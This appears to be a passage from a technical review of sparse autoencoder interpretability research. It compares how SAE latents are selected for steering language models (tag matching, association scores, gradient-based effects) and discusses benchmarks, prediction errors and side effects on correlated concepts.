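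$$F_1^c = \max_{\tau}\ \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \dfrac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}\,FP + FN}$$

where $\pi_0 = 0.001$ is the frequency that every tag is treated as having. The small value makes false positives expensive and so favours a high threshold. Jørgensen and Hansen think this suits the data because users often leave out secondary topics. A post about applying for a PhD may mention Europe without having a "Europe" tag, and a latent for Europe that is active on a few words of it should not count as predicting the tag. With a high threshold, only posts that are mainly about Europe count.

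They filter the matches with Arad and colleagues' output score, using a threshold of 0.001. To steer, they hold the latent at a fixed value on every token and add back the reconstruction error. For each latent, they try 20 values on 20 instructions. Over repeated splits, they choose the best value on three quarters of the instructions and score it on the rest. The real improvement over AxBench is probably a less noisy choice of strength. They present the separate strength for each latent as a departure from AxBench, but AxBench, as Wu, Arora and colleagues describe it, already chose the strength for each concept, using only five responses per strength.

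On Gemma-2-9B, the latents from several Stack Exchange sites scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference. As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents, using the latents' old Neuronpedia descriptions, and got results largely consistent with AxBench's low SAE scores. More lenient scoring alone therefore can't explain their gain.

Prompting still scored higher overall. The gap between latents and prompts mostly closed on the concept score, so latents lagged mainly in fluency and instruction following. In one response that scored 1.5 out of 2, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then, because the latent was for alcohol, warned against excessive drinking.

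### What the LoRA comparison leaves out

The pipeline selects the concepts as well as the latents. It compares many tags with about 131,000 dictionary latents and scores only the best matches, whereas LoRA had to learn every concept on AxBench's list. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used different concepts and layers, rather than training LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags.

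Their results suggest that the new concepts are easier. Prompting also scored clearly better on the tags than on Neuronpedia's descriptions. They note that this may be because the model understands simple labels such as "baseball" better. LoRA might also score better on the tags for the same reason. LoReFT, another trained baseline, had scored higher than LoRA on the same model.

The method also uses a lot of labelled data. Tag matching uses large collections of tagged posts, whereas AxBench gave each supervised method 144 examples per concept. Tag matching uses the labels only to select a latent and leaves the SAE's directions fixed, so a good result is still evidence that the dictionary contains useful directions, although the method is no longer unsupervised.

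AxBench's SAE-A method also chose latents from labelled texts, but it used a fixed list of concepts and did not improve steering. Selection by association worked much better when Jørgensen and Hansen could drop every tag without a good match. Their larger collection of texts and better choice of steering strength may explain part of the difference. The difference still suggests that much of the gain comes from avoiding concepts that the dictionary represents poorly.

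Some of the gain comes from the selected latents themselves, which steered better than random latents even with their original Neuronpedia descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their parameters on layer 32 and seven of the eleven sites, and the results also held on layer 17 and the other four sites. They could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with Llama Scope SAEs, so the success may depend on the model or the dictionary.

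To settle the matter, a comparison would have to train LoRA and ReFT-r1 on the same tags and separately report how many tags have a usable latent. It might show that the SAE matches supervised methods on the concepts it covers but is of no use for the rest.

### Association and the effect of an intervention

Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that removing the output-score filter barely changed their results, because a latent that is active on a topic need not cause the model to write about it. By contrast, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, choosing the latents with the top statistical association scores was not the most effective option. Latents with directions close to a probe's direction steered about as well, so adding them may help when an SAE has split a concept.

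Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why the two can differ. By association they mean anything a researcher can calculate from natural activations and outputs, such as a correlation, a difference in means or a probe weight. The quantity of interest for an intervention is its effect on the output. With $F$ for the log-probability of the answer and $\Delta(h)$ for the change that the intervention makes to the activations $h$, the effect is, to a first approximation,

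$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h)^{\top}\,\nabla F(h)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla F$ measures how sensitive the answer is to each coordinate, and computing it takes one backward pass per prompt.

They first show that association does not in general determine this effect. Suppose natural prompts never move the activations in a certain direction. We could then change how the model responds to that direction without changing its behaviour on any natural prompt. Every correlation and probe weight would stay the same, but the effect of steering partly along that direction could take any value. The dormant directions behind the interpretability illusion are close to this case.

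In the experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. This result is less damaging than it sounds because Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, and the differences among eleven vectors span at most ten dimensions. More varied prompts would cover more directions.

Their main theorem concerns a linear probe, which also implies a prediction of how far an edit should move the answer. The theorem splits the error in this prediction exactly into three parts:

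- The model's response may be curved, so the slope that the probe fits across prompts differs from the model's sensitivity at each one.
- The probe may credit a latent with the effect of something that varies along with it, whereas the edit moves the latent alone or acts at token positions that the probe does not read.
- The size of the edit may vary from prompt to prompt, as it does when a latent is set to zero, and the model may be unusually sensitive on the prompts with large edits.

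A two-coordinate example illustrates the second part. If the activations are always $(x, x)$ and the output is the second coordinate, a probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly. Raising the first coordinate by 1 raises the probe's prediction by 1 but doesn't change the output. Similarly, a latent could be active on every Japanese city while later layers read the country from a different direction.

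### How far the predictions miss

Guo and colleagues tested four models, each with a public SAE at one layer, on tasks that included countries' capitals and languages. They first selected candidate latents with FDFI, a feature-importance method that accounts for dependence between latents. The table gives the median size of the gradient-based effect as a share of what the probe implied. It also shows how often each prediction had the right sign when the researchers set a latent to zero, and on how many tasks each score's top-ranked latent was the one with the largest steering effect.

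| Model | Effect / probe's prediction | Right sign: gradient / probe | Largest effect found: FDFI / probe / gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% / 21% | 1 / 0 / 4 of 6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% / 22% | 0 / 0 / 4 of 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% / 17% | 0 / 0 / 4 of 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% / 35% | 2 / 1 / 4 of 4 |

The probe predicts the correct sign less often than the 50% expected from coin flips, partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probe reads only the last position of the prompt, so it predicts no effect for a latent that is active only earlier. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had a clear gradient-based effect even though the probe predicted almost none. Averaging over positions removed most of this problem, but the probes still overstated the effects.

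One example, picked after the main results were in, uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Removing the latent that FDFI ranked first barely changed that probability. Removing the latent it ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, although the edit was a quarter as large.

Guo and colleagues also chose sets of up to ten latents per task and measured the effect of removing each set on new prompts. For every model and task, gradient-selected sets had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights. They also had larger average effects than FDFI's sets in three of the four models.

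These findings are compatible with Jørgensen and Hansen's success. A probe's estimate of an effect's size can be off by a factor of 20 or more, but a researcher who tries 20 steering strengths doesn't need to know the size in advance. Making a response mention baseball also requires less precision than changing the probability of one answer. Association may therefore be good enough for finding a latent on a broad topic, but poor at predicting how a specific edit will affect a specific fact.

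The gradient is also less reliable for large interventions. It predicted steering well when the latent moved by as much as its maximum observed activation, but at five times that distance, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents. Steering often uses strengths in that range, where a test that performs a large intervention, such as the output score, may be safer. Even this kind of screening leaves some latents that do not steer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) selects latents that are more active on task prompts than on neutral ones, then discards those that hardly change the model's output. In a nine-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the remaining latents at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 still produced no response at the highest strength tested.

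### What else a well-chosen latent changes

A latent that steers strongly towards its concept may also introduce other concepts. Arad and colleagues found that latents with high input scores tended to promote words that often occur next to their top token. With one such latent, whose top token was "contact", the model kept writing "lenses". Jørgensen and Hansen report several cases in which steering towards a country made the model write in a local language. A latent labelled "spain" produced computer code with Spanish comments, which the judge scored zero for the concept. They treat that score as the judge's mistake, which is reasonable when evaluating steering. The output is still a concern for isolating an attribute, because RAVEL requires a method to separate pairs such as country and language.

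Mueller and colleagues tested this kind of side effect with concepts whose correlations they could control. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The four concepts varied independently by default, but the researchers could correlate positive sentiment with science by including more sentences that had both. They varied this correlation from 0 to 1. The test sentences had no such correlation, so a latent that had merged the two concepts would do badly on them.

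They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, including ReLU and TopK SAEs and a "sparse shift" autoencoder, which learns from the differences between the activations of two sentences. For the supervised comparison, they trained a separate linear probe for each value of each concept. They then found the SAE latent that correlated best with each value and compared its correlation with the probe's.

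The probes did clearly better up to a training correlation of 0.9. Above that they deteriorated sharply, because a probe trained on data where positive sentences are nearly always about science can't separate positive sentiment from science. The sparse shift autoencoder stayed stable even at a correlation of 1, as its theory predicts. Most SAE latents responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over several latents. A probe typically needed about ten of them before its accuracy levelled off, so picking the single best latent loses information however good the selection is.

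### Steering under controlled correlations

For the causal test, Mueller and colleagues set the best latent for each value to five times its maximum activation and added the reconstruction error back. Probes at the model's last layer then measured how far every concept had moved. With $\Delta_{ij}$ for the change in value $j$ when they steered towards value $i$, the selectivity of a latent is

$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|}$$

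where the sum covers all values of the other three concepts. A latent that moved only its own concept would have an unlimited score. The table shows the mean selectivity at training correlations of 0.1 and 0.9, with the best latent in parentheses.

| SAE | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.67 (0.85) |
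| Sparse shift | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.36 (0.83) |

The sum runs over seven to nine values, so a latent can score below 1 even if it moves its own concept more than any other. With eight other values, a selectivity of 0.3 means that they moved, on average, about 40% as far as the target. That is still a large side effect for concepts as unrelated as tense and domain.

Each latent affected several concepts on its own, probably because later layers use the same direction for more than one purpose. If so, a cleaner dictionary at the same layer might not remove the problem. Correlated training data do not explain it, because raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the mean selectivity in only two of the six comparisons and raised it in the other four. Interference between latents does not explain it either. When Mueller and colleagues steered with two latents at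 once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects.

The experiment provides limited evidence about how SAEs compare with supervised methods. Mueller and colleagues steered only with SAE latents, so a probe direction or a DAS subspace might have had similar side effects. The last-layer probes were also trained on ordinary sentences, and they may be unreliable here because steering at five times the maximum activation can produce vectors unlike any that those sentences produce.

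The same experiment gives the most direct evidence on whether better selection improves isolation. Mueller and colleagues repeated it with latents chosen by their gradient-based effect on the target, much as Guo and colleagues recommend. The effects became much larger, but selectivity was generally slightly lower. Searching for the largest effect does not discourage choosing latents that also move other concepts, and neither does filtering on output scores or matching topic tags. Training masks on RAVEL does discourage this, but even with those masks, the SAEs in *MIB* scored below DAS.
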